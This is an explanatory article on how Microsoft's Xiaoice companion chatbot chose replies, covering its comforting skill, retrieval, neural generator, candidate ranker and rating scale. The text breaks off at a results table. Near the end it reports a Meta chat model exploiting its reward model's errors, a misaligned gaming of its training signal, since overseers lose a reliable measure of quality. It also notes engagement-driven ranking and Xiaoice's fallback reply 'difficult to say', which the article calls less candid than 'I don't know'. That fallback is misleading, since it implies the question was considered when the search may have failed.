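One skill, "Comforting Me for 33 Days", started when the system detected an extremely negative emotion in a user's message. It used the same mechanism as General Chat but had its own database of replies. The name probably alludes to 失恋33天, a 2011 Chinese film about a break-up. Yongdong Wang mentioned a "33-day breakup therapy course" in a 2016 Nautilus essay, so some form of the skill is older than the sixth generation.

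Zhou and colleagues count the comforting skill among Xiaoice's most popular and report that it had been triggered in more than 50 million sessions. Users had exchanged more than 30 billion turns with Xiaoice by May 2018. At 23 turns per session, that would be about 1.3 billion sessions, so the skill would have been triggered in roughly one in 26. This is a rough estimate, because early sessions were shorter and the skill did not exist from the beginning.

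The system started the skill when a classifier judged a message to be extremely negative. Users did not have to ask for it, so calling it popular is a little misleading. Some of the messages that led to the 50 million sessions will have been jokes or exaggerations, and one unhappy person could account for many sessions. The count also doesn't show whether anyone felt better afterwards.

Microsoft favoured hand-written scripts for most skills because they made the system predictable, but the comforting skill was an exception. The system found and ranked replies to distressed users much as it did for small talk, even though predictability might have been especially useful then.

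### What the empathy consisted of

Xiaoice's empathy came from a set of classifiers that labelled the user, heuristics that turned those labels into a description of a suitable reply, and a fixed character that the reply had to match. This could produce good results. Shum and colleagues describe a conversation of 34 turns, held after midnight, in which the system labelled a tired woman's mood as "lost". It tried to cheer her up, and the labels changed to "happy" and "love". When they went back to "sad" and "lost", Xiaoice asked her more questions, and she began to talk about her boyfriend. Shum and colleagues say that she felt much better by the end. They chose the conversation and interpreted it themselves, but it is useful for a companion to ask questions when a user's mood changes.

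The labels could be wrong, however. Zhou and colleagues tested the whole module on live users but give no accuracy for the separate classifiers, so it is hard to tell how often they made mistakes. A system that has to choose among five emotions could easily mislabel sarcasm or mixed feelings. Even correct labels leave a lot out. The entries for turn 11, for example, don't record why the user had been sad, or whether he would have liked advice, sympathy or a distraction.

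Xiaoice could also keep track of a user's situation and feelings and still reply harshly. In an exchange in Wang's essay, it asks, unprompted, whether a user is feeling better after a break-up. The user replies that they are in a bad mood and still miss the other person. Xiaoice answers, "You are so persistent", and warns that people who can't get over the past have no future.

People may also express despair in calm or joking language, which a trigger for extreme emotion could easily miss. Zhou and colleagues give a long, bantering conversation as an example of how Xiaoice wins a user's trust. At turn 12, the user asks what the point of living is if even Xiaoice thinks love is out of reach. The user had been teasing Xiaoice throughout, so the remark may well have been melodrama. Without asking whether the user was serious, Xiaoice replied that love just felt unreal and full of fantasy, and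 one turn later it suggested going to bed.

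## Three sources of possible replies: stored conversations, a neural network and a knowledge graph

Once the system had rewritten a message and chosen a skill, Core Chat collected possible replies, or candidates, from a database of stored messages and replies, a neural network, and a database of sentences from lectures and news reports, which it searched using a knowledge graph. According to Zhou and colleagues, General Chat and the Domain Chats shared this design and differed only in their data. For example, the music chat running at turn 11 of the Ashin conversation had its own databases and neural network.

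### Stored conversations

The paired database held messages and their replies. Microsoft took these pairs from online sources such as social networks, forums, bulletin boards and the comments under news stories. After Xiaoice launched in May 2014, Microsoft also saved its conversations with users.

Many of the internet pairs were unsuitable as they stood. People on forums are often rude, and most of them don't write like an affectionate girl of 18. Microsoft therefore ran every stored pair through the software that labelled users' messages, which turned it into

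$$(Q_c,\ R,\ \mathbf{e}_Q,\ \mathbf{e}_R)$$

Here $R$ is the stored reply and $Q_c$ is the message before it, rewritten to make sense on its own. The two empathy vectors describe the people who wrote the message and the reply. The software worked out the vectors from the surrounding conversation, details of the web page and, for subscribed users, their profiles. Microsoft kept only pairs whose replies were empathetic and fitted the persona. It also removed pairs with personal information, garbled code, inappropriate content or spelling mistakes.

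Shum and colleagues explain that retrieval then worked much like a web search, with the user's message as the query. Microsoft indexed the database with Lucene, a free search program, and searched it in two ways. Keyword search found stored messages that shared words with the new one. Semantic search compared lists of numbers that a neural network had learned to assign to sentences, so "I failed my exam" could match "didn't pass the test" though they share no words. Together the two searches supplied up to 400 candidate replies.

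The search used only the rewritten message, not the response empathy vector. Even when the vector specified a cheerful reply, the search could return gloomy ones, which the candidate ranker had to handle later. The replies were more likely to fit Xiaoice's persona, because Microsoft had filtered the whole database for it in advance.

Zhou and colleagues rate the retrieved candidates high in quality but low in coverage. For example, a film released that morning would not be in the database.

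### Reusing Xiaoice's own replies

By May 2018 Microsoft had collected more than 30 billion pairs from Xiaoice's own chats, about 2,000 times the 15 million pieces of conversation it reportedly had at launch. Zhou and colleagues do not give the smaller number of pairs left after filtering. They report that Xiaoice was by then retrieving 70% of its responses from its own past conversations.

Shum and colleagues also give 30 billion as the number of conversation *turns*. This suggests that each pair was one turn, a user's message and Xiaoice's reply. If so, 70% of the time Xiaoice gave a reply it had given before.

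People could have originally written some of that 70% of replies. Suppose that in 2014 a user wrote "I'm tired" and Xiaoice answered with a line from a forum, "Go to bed, then". The system would store the message and the line as a new pair. When someone else wrote "so tired today", the system could find the line through either pair, and each further use would pair it with another wording of the same message. Xiaoice could therefore recognise more messages without anyone writing new replies. The reuse probably also helped keep the character consistent, since the replies had all come from the same character.

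The same loop could preserve mistakes. If a user wrote "I'm tired of him" and got "Go to bed, then", the system might store that pair. The next time someone wrote "I'm tired of him", the message would match the stored one exactly. The filter removed replies that were offensive or out of character, but a polite reply to a misunderstood message could pass it. The ranker gave the system another chance to reject the reply. Zhou and colleagues do not mention removing pairs because users had reacted badly to the reply, although the logs would often have contained the reaction.

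Working this way is also a little awkward for a companion. In the Ashin conversation, Xiaoice sends the user a song and says it is "specially for you". The song may well have suited him, but Xiaoice had quite possibly sent other users the same sentence.

Given the 70% figure, pairs from the internet, the neural network, the lecture and news sentences, and replies written by staff must together have supplied the remaining 30%. Some of the reused replies may originally have come from the neural network, so its total contribution could have been larger than its share of that 30%.

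### A neural network that wrote new replies

Xiaoice gained a neural response generator with its fifth generation in August 2017. Until then, Core Chat had relied on retrieval. The generator learned from the paired database, but it could also reply on subjects the database did not cover.

The neural network had two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder read the user's rewritten message one word at a time and turned it into lists of numbers. The decoder used these numbers to write the reply, also one word at a time, until it produced an end-of-sentence marker. Both parts were recurrent networks, which means that they carried a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each word to the next as a running summary of the words so far.

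Networks trained on many people's conversations tend to have no stable character. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016), which describes the model that Xiaoice's generator resembled, calls its ordinary network the consensus of 70,000 Twitter users. If someone asks such a network its age, the answer may come from a schoolboy one time and from his mother the next. The remedy was to give the network an extra list of numbers that represented the speaker. Xiaoice's generator used the empathy vectors for this purpose, and combined them into one list:

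$$\mathbf{v} = \sigma(W_Q^{\top}\mathbf{e}_Q + W_R^{\top}\mathbf{e}_R)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_Q$ and $\mathbf{e}_R$ are the labels for the user and for the reply wanted, each written as $k$ numbers. $W_Q$ and $W_R$ are $k \times d$ tables of adjustable numbers that convert each list into one of length $d$. The system adds the two converted lists and applies the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which converts every number to one between 0 and 1. The result, $\mathbf{v}$, depends on both the user and the character, and Zhou and colleagues describe it as an attempt to model Xiaoice's manner towards that user.

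The decoder was built from gated recurrent units, which learn how much of the hidden state to keep at each step. At step $t$ it took the previous hidden state $\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$, the current word written as a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}_t$, and $\mathbf{v}$, and calculated:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbf{u}_t &= \sigma(W_u^{\top}[\mathbf{h}_{t-1};\mathbf{x}_t;\mathbf{v}])\\
\mathbf{z}_t &= \sigma(W_z^{\top}[\mathbf{h}_{t-1};\mathbf{x}_t;\mathbf{v}])\\
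\mathbf{l}_t &= \tanh(W_l^{\top}[\mathbf{z}_t\odot\mathbf{h}_{t-1};\mathbf{x}_t;\mathbf{v}])\\
\mathbf{h}_t &= (1-\mathbf{u}_t)\odot\mathbf{h}_{t-1}+\mathbf{u}_t\odot\mathbf{l}_t
\end{aligned}$$

The semicolons join lists end to end, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. The third line computes a proposed new hidden state, $\mathbf{l}_t$. The "reset gate" $\mathbf{z}_t$ controls how much of the old state goes into the proposal, and the "update gate" $\mathbf{u}_t$ controls how much of the proposal goes into the new state. If one number in the old state is 0.8, the proposal for it is −0.5 and the update gate is 0.1, the new value is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) = 0.67$, which is still close to the old one. The list $\mathbf{v}$ appears in the first three lines and enters the network again at every word, so its influence does not have to last from the start of the sentence.

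From the hidden state, the decoder gave every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words:

$$p(R\mid Q_c,\mathbf{e}_Q,\mathbf{e}_R)=\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(r_t\mid Q_c,\mathbf{e}_Q,\mathbf{e}_R,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the generator with a message from the Ashin conversation, "You like Ashin that much", and the candidate reply "why not?". If the network gave "why" a probability of 0.2, then "not" 0.5, the question mark 0.9 and the end marker 0.8, the whole reply would have a probability of 0.072, the product of the four.

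Training adjusted the network's numbers, written together as $\theta$, to fit the $M$ pairs in the training data:

$$\arg\max_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p_{\theta}\left(R^{(i)}\mid Q_c^{(i)},\mathbf{e}_Q^{(i)},\mathbf{e}_R^{(i)}\right)$$

The generator was trained to imitate the stored replies, by finding the parameter values that made those replies as probable as possible given the messages and labels that went with them. The formula did not include how the user felt afterwards or whether the user kept talking, so any empathy in the generator's replies had to come from the examples and the labels.

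Microsoft used beam search to generate up to 20 candidate replies from the trained network. This method keeps a small number of the most probable unfinished sentences, extends each by one word, discards all but the best, and repeats until the sentences are complete.

Some of these 20 replies probably repeated the same idea. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, a Google chatbot, and lists ten replies that beam search found to the question "Why do you like the ocean?" Seven are versions of "I don't like the ocean. I love it", and the other three ask why the user doesn't like it. When the same network chose words partly at random, it gave ten clearly different answers, which mentioned snorkelling, Hawaii and the smell of the sea. Meena was a different model in a different language, but Xiaoice also used beam search.

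Zhou and colleagues say that their generator's replies were well formed but often short. One likely reason is that multiplying word probabilities, as above, favours short replies. A reply of twelve words at 0.7 each has a probability of about 0.014, well below that of "why not?", although the network gave nearly every word of it a higher probability. The generator was also unreliable on facts. A network of this kind may answer a question about tomorrow's weather with "sunny" because that is a common answer, so Xiaoice used a separate weather skill.

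#### "How old are you?"

Zhou and colleagues compared some of Xiaoice's answers with those of a generator that had no persona, to show what the persona added. The generator without a persona gives its age as 16, then as 18 when the question is worded slightly differently. Xiaoice answers 18 both times. When a user then asks whether it was also 18 last year, Xiaoice replies that it made a wish to stay 18 forever and the wish has come true, which is consistent with the unchanging age in its profile.

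However, the comparison is not a controlled test. It uses a few chosen examples, and the two systems differed in training data as well as persona. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* reports that a generator with a persona also gave different answers to repeated questions about its age, so adding a persona does not reliably fix the problem. Xiaoice's filtered database may also have helped. If most of the replies the generator learned from already fitted an 18-year-old girl, it could have picked up her age from them, with little help from $\mathbf{v}$.

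### Lectures, news quotations and the knowledge graph

The unpaired database contained single sentences from public lectures and from quotations in news reports, some of which could serve as replies. Microsoft knew who had said each sentence, so it could work out an empathy vector for each one and discard those that did not suit Xiaoice's persona.

A search of this database was likely to return a sentence that repeated what the user had just said. With the paired database, the system matched the user's message against a stored message and returned the reply that had followed it. Here it could only match the user's message against the possible replies themselves. If a user remarked that Beijing is a big city, the closest match was likely to be another sentence saying that Beijing is a big city.

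Microsoft solved this by adding related topics from a knowledge graph to the search. The company started with Satori, its own very large graph, in which each fact $(h, r, t)$ joins a head $h$ to a tail $t$ by a relation $r$. It kept a fact only if people often mentioned $h$ and $t$ in the same conversations, judging by the paired database. The pairs it kept included Einstein and relativity, and quantum physics and Schrödinger's cat. Satori presumably also linked Beijing to its administrative districts and its telephone code, but this filter would have removed those facts because few people chat about them.

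For the message "tell me about Beijing", the search had three steps:

1. The system identified the topic, "Beijing".
2. It looked up to 20 related topics in the graph and scored them with a model trained on examples that people had labelled. These included "Badaling Great Wall", a much-visited stretch of the wall near the city, and "Beijing snacks".
3. It searched the unpaired database for sentences that matched the original and related topics together, and took up to 400 of them as candidates.

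The knowledge graph supplied search terms for Xiaoice's replies. People had written the sentences that the search found, and none of the three steps checked them against the facts in the graph. If a speaker in an old news report had given the wrong length for the Great Wall, the search could still have returned the quotation. For this purpose, the graph was closer to a list of topics people like to discuss together than to an encyclopedia.

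Zhou and colleagues considered these candidates worse overall than those from stored conversations, although they covered many more topics. They were also much longer and more informative than the neural network's candidates.

### Up to 820 candidates

One message could therefore produce as many as

$$400 + 20 + 400 = 820$$

candidates. The neural network accounted for at most 20 of them, or about 2% of a full pool. Its share was larger when the searches found little, which is also when Xiaoice needed it most.

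The most useful source depended on the message. For "I'm so tired", the paired database probably had hundreds of good replies, and a sentence from a lecture on sleep would have sounded odd. For "tell me about Beijing", a quotation about the Great Wall gave the user something to respond to, whereas the neural network might have produced only "Beijing is nice". If a user made a strange joke about their landlord's parrot, neither database was likely to contain a suitable reply, but the network could still generate a sentence about a parrot. In the tests that Zhou and colleagues report, people preferred a combination of retrieval and generation to either alone.

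The sources were not fully independent, because the neural network was trained on the paired database. When that database contained nothing about a subject, the network had no training examples about it either, and could only generate a plausible reply based on conversations about other things.

### Comments on pictures

When a user sent a photograph, Xiaoice was meant to comment on it as a friend might. Zhou and colleagues distinguish this from two more familiar tasks, listing the objects in a picture and describing it. For one photograph, the list is "sunglasses, man", the description is "a man wearing sunglasses taking a selfie", and the comment is "you look handsome in all shades".

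Xiaoice commented on pictures in much the same way as it replied to text. Microsoft collected pictures and people's comments on them from social networks such as Facebook and Instagram, then removed comments that did not suit the persona. Many of the good comments came from pictures shared among friends, classmates and colleagues. A convolutional neural network, which is suited to images, turned each picture into a list of numbers representing its overall content. For a new picture, the system found up to three stored pictures with the most similar lists and took their comments as candidates. A second network, adapted from Microsoft's image-captioning software, wrote new comments, with extra parts to control their mood and style. A ranker then scored all the candidates. Picture comments had no third source corresponding to the lecture and news sentences used for text.

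In one example, someone in a photograph poses as if propping up the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and Xiaoice asks whether it should help. Shum and colleagues write that Xiaoice detected the pose before replying. But tourists often take this photograph and their friends often make the same joke, so a search for similar pictures could have found the reply without any part of the system recognising what the person was doing. A system that relied on overall similarity might also offer to help hold up the tower when nobody was in the picture.

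Another example shows a swollen foot. The comment says the injury looks bad and asks whether it hurts, a kind reply that would suit almost any injury.

### The move to large language models

Xiaoice's makers knew that other researchers wanted to replace systems like theirs with a single network. Zhou and colleagues argued for keeping many parts because a companion must also do things, such as look up the weather or control a lamp, that a network trained only on conversation cannot do.

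In January 2020 Adiwardana and colleagues at Google argued the opposite with Meena, a single network with 2.6 billion adjustable numbers, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. It had no database of replies to search, and its only context was up to seven previous turns. For each message it generated 20 candidates and chose the most probable one, adjusting for length. Human judges found its replies sensible and specific far more often than Xiaoice's, but the comparison put Xiaoice at a disadvantage. The Xiaoice team told Google's researchers that the version they had tested, on Weibo, was a limited one with the "smallest index" and would give less satisfactory responses. That remark also shows how much a retrieval system depends on the size of its store.

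Companion chatbots of 2025 and 2026 generally use a large language model to write replies. Like Xiaoice's generator, it writes word by word, but it is much larger and has learned from far more than conversations. It also takes ordinary text as input, so a developer can give it a few paragraphs describing the character along with the recent conversation, whereas Xiaoice's generator worked from one message and a list of labels.

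Chatbots still use retrieval and knowledge graphs, but mainly to find information for the language model that writes the reply. *Memoria* (2025) describes a system that summarises each session and builds a knowledge graph of what the individual user has told it, giving more weight to recent conversations. When the user writes, the system passes the relevant parts of the summaries and the graph to the language model. Xiaoice's graph, by contrast, recorded which topics people in general discuss together.

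Selecting the right information appears to matter even for models that can read a whole conversation history. *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared giving four language models a user's entire history with giving them organised summaries, memories of particular events and a profile of the user. The organised version raised scores for emotional intelligence by 11.4%. The company behind the system ran the comparison and used another language model as the judge, so the result is better evidence of how the replies read than of how users felt.

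It is also hard to tell when a reply needs a memory. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,218 messages from ten people's real relationships with an AI companion, lasting up to 120 days. In a random sample, only 3.4% of the users' messages depended on anything outside the current thread, and what they depended on was typically more than 2,000 messages back. The programs tested for detecting these messages did little better than chance. Language models also brought up the past more often when the researchers labelled earlier messages "memories", even if nothing from the past was relevant.

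The 3.4% figure is based on about 40 messages, and ten people is a small sample. Still, it may help explain how Xiaoice worked despite emptying its working memory after every session. On these figures, a companion that remembers only the current conversation can respond suitably to most messages, but the few it fails on may be the ones users rely on to judge whether it knows them.

#### The Xiaoice company's own models

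Information about the company's adoption of language models comes mostly from announcements and interviews. In the 2026 interview with 凤凰网, Li dates an early step to February 2023, when the company released 小冰链 ("Xiaoice chain"), which worked through a problem in written steps and could then act. He said such chains were not yet reliable.

The clearest evidence concerns the copies of real people sold through X Eva. In May 2023, Kate Yuan of the trade news service JW Insights reported that the company had launched a "GPT Clone Program" in China and Japan. The program would use large language models, among other techniques, to build each clone from three to five minutes of video and the person's social network data. Global Times' *Online avatar actualized, providing emotional connection but with potential uncanny risks* adds that the clones ran on the company's own language model, XLLM. Feng,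 in *China's AI giants cosy up to virtual companions*, reported that X Eva had become China's most popular service of its kind, but that Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance were also building companions with generative AI.

On 4 January 2024 the company announced that it had registered a "Xiaoice Large Model" in China. Li told TMTPost that month that the company had been developing large-model technology since 2021 and had chosen to build "hybrid models", a term he does not explain in the published interview. The company's assistant on third-party platforms, such as phones made by the Chinese company OPPO, was "gradually transitioning" to large models, so the older technology was still in use there nearly ten years after the launch.

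These announcements are hard to reconcile with Li's later complaint that he was not allowed to train large models in China in 2023. He told 凤凰网 that by the end of that year the Japanese team had six of the top ten models in a Japanese ranking, including the first, but that the Chinese team could not benefit. The model registered in China may have come from work done before 2023 or been adapted from someone else's. The registration shows only that the company had a model to offer there. Neither interview explains who trained it, or whether the original girl character ever stopped drawing replies from stored conversations.

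## How one reply was chosen

Core Chat could have as many as 820 candidate replies to a message. A model that Zhou and colleagues call the candidate ranker scored them all so that the system could choose one. The ranker was a boosted tree, like the models that handled changes of topic. *Adapting Boosting for Information Retrieval Measures* (Wu, Burges and colleagues, 2010) describes the method, which was designed to rank search results. Jianfeng Gao co-wrote both that paper and the later main paper on Xiaoice.

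### What the ranker compared

The trees did not work on the words of a reply directly. Other programs first turned each candidate into a list of scores, or "features", which measured four things:

- how well the reply followed from the user's last message
- how well it suited the whole conversation
- how closely its empathy vector matched the one the system wanted
- how closely the user's message resembled the stored one (for candidates from the paired database only)

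To judge whether a reply followed from a message or a conversation, the system used deep semantic similarity models. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) explains that such a model has two neural networks. One turns the message $x$ into a list of numbers, $f_1(x)$, and the other turns the reply $y$ into a list of the same length, $f_2(y)$. The model treats the two lists as arrows and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

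$$\text{sim}(x,y)=\cos\big(f_1(x),f_2(y)\big)=\frac{f_1(x)\cdot f_2(y)}{\lVert f_1(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_2(y)\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Engineers can train the networks on sets of one message, a better reply $y^+$ and a worse reply $y^-$. Training tries to widen the gap between the two replies' scores, $\Delta=\text{sim}(x,y^+)-\text{sim}(x,y^-)$, by reducing

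$$L(\Delta)=\log\left(1+e^{-\gamma\Delta}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling number. If $\gamma$ is 10, a gap of 0.3 in the right direction gives a loss of about 0.05, and the same gap in the wrong direction gives about 3.05. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model has in the wrong order. Microsoft trained Xiaoice's models on human conversations, so the better reply was presumably the one a person had actually given.

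"Similarity" is a slightly misleading name for this. *Emulating Human Conversations using Convolutional Neural Network-based IR* (2016), which describes a chatbot ranker that uses the same kind of model, distinguishes a reply's relevance to a message from similarity of meaning. If someone writes "I have a pain in my stomach", "My stomach hurts" would be an odd reply, though it means almost the same thing. "Have you been drinking hot water?" has a quite different meaning but is a natural reply, at least in China, where hot water is a common home remedy.

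Microsoft trained one set of these models on single exchanges and another on whole conversations. The whole-conversation models were most useful when the user wrote something like "OK", "why" or "I don't know". Almost anything can follow "OK", so the system needed the earlier conversation to rule out bad replies.

The system also calculated an empathy vector for each candidate, using the same classifiers that had labelled the user's message. The classifiers labelled the candidate with the user's message and the conversation so far as context. The ranker then received scores for how well these labels matched the response empathy vector. At turn 11 of the Ashin conversation, for example, a candidate labelled "happy" and favourable to Ashin would have matched on both sentiment and opinion.

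Using the same classifiers twice saved work but left no independent check on them. If the sentiment classifier mistook sarcasm for cheerfulness, a sarcastic candidate would appear to match a request for a cheerful reply. A candidate could also score highly for matching the mood, intent and opinion that the heuristics had specified, even if those were wrong for that user.

For candidates from the paired database, the system also compared the user's message with the stored message that the reply had originally answered. Some of the resulting scores measured shared words, with more weight for rare words like "stomach" than for common ones like "have", and others measured similarity in meaning. These scores could help the ranker reject a reply that sounded fine but had answered a different question. Sentences generated by the neural network or taken from lectures and news reports had no stored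 message, so the ranker assessed them without these scores.

### A ranking with invented scores

Zhou and colleagues do not publish the ranker's scores for any reply, so the numbers in this example are invented. The user writes "I have a pain in my stomach". Three of the candidate replies are from the paper. "Oh no, does it hurt a lot?" is an invented example of what the neural network might have written.

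| Candidate | Fit with message | Fit with conversation | Empathy match | Match with stored message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise is good for your health. | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | none | 0.3 |
| Have you been drinking hot water? | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| Come and talk to me, just distract yourself. | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.8 |
| Oh no, does it hurt a lot? | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 | none | 1.5 |

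Suppose that the ranker has only three trees, whose results it adds up:

1. If the fit with the message and the fit with the conversation are both above 0.5, add 0.8. Otherwise add 0.2.
2. If the empathy match is above 0.7, add 0.7. Otherwise add 0.1.
3. If the match with the stored message is above 0.8, add 0.3. Otherwise add nothing.

The invitation to talk gets 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.8. The question about hot water fits the message better but gets only 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.2, because the second tree adds so much for empathy match. A real ranker would usually have many more trees, and would learn the cut-off points and the amounts to add from labelled examples. With different labels, the question about hot water could rank first.

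### A random draw from the good replies

The system drew its reply at random from all the candidates that scored above a fixed threshold, so it did not always send the one with the highest score. With a threshold of 1.4 in the invented example, it could send either the invitation to talk or "Oh no, does it hurt a lot?". Zhou and colleagues do not say whether every reply above the threshold had the same chance. If they all did, the difference between 1.8 and 1.5 had no effect on which reply was chosen.

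Shum and colleagues, in their more general account of social chatbots, describe sending the top-ranked reply, which can make a chatbot repeat itself. Someone who began every evening's chat with "I'm tired" would tend to get the same answer, because the candidates and their scores would be much the same each time. If the system instead drew at random from ten equally likely replies above the threshold, the chance of getting the same one on two particular evenings would be one in ten. Zhou and colleagues don't explain why they used a random draw, but variety is the obvious benefit.

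A random draw also makes the system less dependent on a single score. The highest of 820 scores may well be high partly because the ranker overrated that reply. But the draw also means the system sometimes picks an adequate reply over a better one, and it could make Xiaoice less consistent. "I love spicy food" and "I can't eat spicy food" might both be acceptable answers to a question about dinner, and the draw could produce one on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

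### When there was no valid reply

Xiaoice used an editorial response when its databases contained no match, when a model failed or took too long, or when the user's message contained something improper. Zhou and colleagues wanted even these responses to be empathetic and to keep the conversation going. They rejected safe replies such as "I don't know" and "I am still learning to answer your question" in favor of ones such as "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?" or a suggestion to talk about something else.

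This follows from their view that bland replies drive people away in the long run. Asking for the user's opinion gives the user something to say, but it is rather close to the bland questions they criticise for inflating CPS. It is also less candid than "I don't know", because "difficult to say" suggests that Xiaoice has considered the question, when the search may have timed out.

### The three-point scale

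Microsoft trained the ranker on examples that people had labelled by hand. In the version that Zhou and colleagues tested, these came from 50,000 conversations, whereas the models that supplied the ranker's features had learned from 50 million. Each labelled reply had one of three ratings:

- **0:** The reply is not empathetic or not very relevant, and is likely to end the conversation.
- **1:** The reply is acceptable and relevant, and is likely to help keep the conversation going.
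- **2:** The reply is empathetic, fits the persona and makes the user feel delighted and excited. It is likely to "drive the conversation".

Zhou and colleagues print examples, including these:

| User's message | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have a pain in my stomach. | Exercise is good for your health. | Have you been drinking hot water? | Come and talk to me, just distract yourself. |
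| I feel so stupid. | The elephant has a high IQ. | Learn more and improve yourself. | That is what lots of smart people say about themselves. |
| I did not pass the exam. | It depends on whom you compare against. | Don't worry, try it next time. | At least you don't have to wonder if you can pass. |

The replies rated 0 are clearly bad. The difference between 1 and 2 is more a matter of taste. The answer to "I feel so stupid" is kind and quick-witted, and much better than telling the user to study. The joke about the exam could cheer up a student who was over it but hurt one who wasn't, so the plainer "Don't worry" is safer.

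In the stomach example, asking about hot water shows some interest in what the user has done about the pain, but the higher-rated reply invites the user to talk to Xiaoice without asking about the pain.

A scale that measured only empathy would probably rate that invitation lower. In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) rated replies from 0 to 2 on each of three measures: expressing warmth or concern, showing understanding of the person's feelings, and gently asking about what the person has not said. They give no credit for advice alone, whereas Microsoft's scale gives "Learn more and improve yourself" a 1. They also do not count an offer to talk as asking about someone's feelings. The invitation might earn a point for warmth, since the Chinese original also suggests that the distraction will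 make things better. "That sounds painful, are you worried about it?" would do well on understanding and asking.

### Empathy and continuation in one number

Each of Microsoft's ratings combines a judgement about empathy with a prediction about whether the user will keep talking, so a caring reply that ends the conversation doesn't fit the scale well. If someone has severe stomach pain, "Please stop chatting and see a doctor" may be the kindest reply, but it deserves a 2 for empathy and a 0 for keeping the user talking.

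A little algebra shows why the ranker could not learn to separate the two. Let $E$ be a reply's empathy and $K$ its tendency to keep the conversation going, each from 0 to 2. If the labelled replies follow the scale exactly, $E$ and $K$ are always equal, and the rating is

$$y=aE+(1-a)K$$

for every value of $a$ from 0 to 1. The ratings therefore fit a ranker that cares only about empathy ($a=1$) and one that cares only about continuation ($a=0$) equally well. For the advice to see a doctor, the formula gives $2a$, which could be anything from 0 to 2. In practice judges must have met mixed cases and chosen some number, but a single number would not record which consideration had decided it.

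It was still reasonable to combine empathy and continuation, because people often respond to empathy by talking more, and a companion can only comfort someone who stays in the conversation. Sharma and colleagues applied their measure of empathy to 235,000 exchanges on TalkLife, a network where people support one another. Replies that asked strong, specific questions about a person's feelings got 47% more responses than those that asked none. People were also 79% more likely to start following a supporter after an exchange that contained some empathy. These are correlations from conversations between humans, but they suggest that empathy and continuation often go together.

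The best argument for the combined scale is that scoring replies only on whether users keep writing would be worse. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* describes a ranker for the Chai platform that learned mainly from whether users kept writing. The system generated several replies and sent the highest-scoring one, which made conversations up to 70% longer. A provocative or evasive reply could score well under that method if users answered it, but Microsoft's judges could give it a 0 for lacking empathy.

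The same TalkLife data show that signs of a good reply can conflict. The questions that drew 47% more replies got 44% fewer "likes". People may answer a question instead of liking it, but a system that learned from replies would rank those questions higher than one that learned from likes.

For comments on pictures, Microsoft relied much more directly on whether users continued the conversation. It used 28 million images with six comments each, assigned ratings of 1 and 2 automatically according to how often users had followed up on a comment, and chose the comments rated 0 at random. Zhou and colleagues define a 2 as an "empathetic comment", but no person had to judge each comment's empathy. After the persona filter had removed some unsuitable comments, those that often got a response counted as empathetic.

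### Reward models

The nearest modern equivalent of the candidate ranker is a reward model, which scores replies based on human preferences. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several replies and the system uses the one with the highest score. This is much like Xiaoice's ranking without the random draw. Developers also use reward models to train language models to write higher-scoring replies.

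Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared two replies and chose the more engaging one. If the reward model gave the chosen reply a score of $r_c$ and the rejected one $r_r$, its loss was

$$-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)=\log\left(1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}\right)$$

This is the formula for the semantic similarity model with $\gamma=1$, applied to preference instead of relevance. Meta's model was a large language model that took the conversation and the character's description as input, so Xiaoice's separate features were unnecessary.

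Meta trained other models to predict users' behaviour, including whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. This distinguished users' behaviour from annotators' preferences. However, the annotators were choosing the more engaging reply, so the approach did not separate empathy from engagement.

A chat model trained against a reward model can also learn to exploit the reward model's errors, which is less of a risk when a model is used only to rank replies. This happened with the twelfth version of Meta's chat model. The reward model preferred it to its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, an unusually high figure, but in a live test engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Xiaoice's ranker could also overrate a bad candidate, but using it to choose a reply did not teach the neural network to write more like that candidate.

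*Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes scoring engagement and emotional fit separately, because the two "may not always align". It gives each its own reward and weight, and subtracts a penalty for safety violations. A designer could then decide how much engagement to give up for a more suitable reply, a choice that Microsoft's ratings left implicit.

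Separate scores would still miss harm that builds up slowly if each covered only one reply. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that language models should be optimised for well-being, gives the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true, but hearing it for weeks can delay facing the situation honestly. Xiaoice's judges also rated individual replies, so their labels could not have captured this kind of harm.

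## Tests in which people rated the replies

In Microsoft's main offline test of Core Chat, people rated replies on the scale used to train the candidate ranker: 0 for poor, 1 for acceptable and 2 for empathetic. Zhou and colleagues compared three systems that used the same ranker. The first chose only among replies retrieved from the paired database, the second only among replies from the neural response generator, and the third, a hybrid, among both. The hybrid was close to Xiaoice's full Core Chat but left out the lecture and news sentences.

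Each system replied to users' messages in a set of existing conversations, and three judges rated every reply. The set contained 4,000 sessions according to the paper's text, but 5,000 according to the caption of the results table.

| | Retrieval only | Neural generator only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
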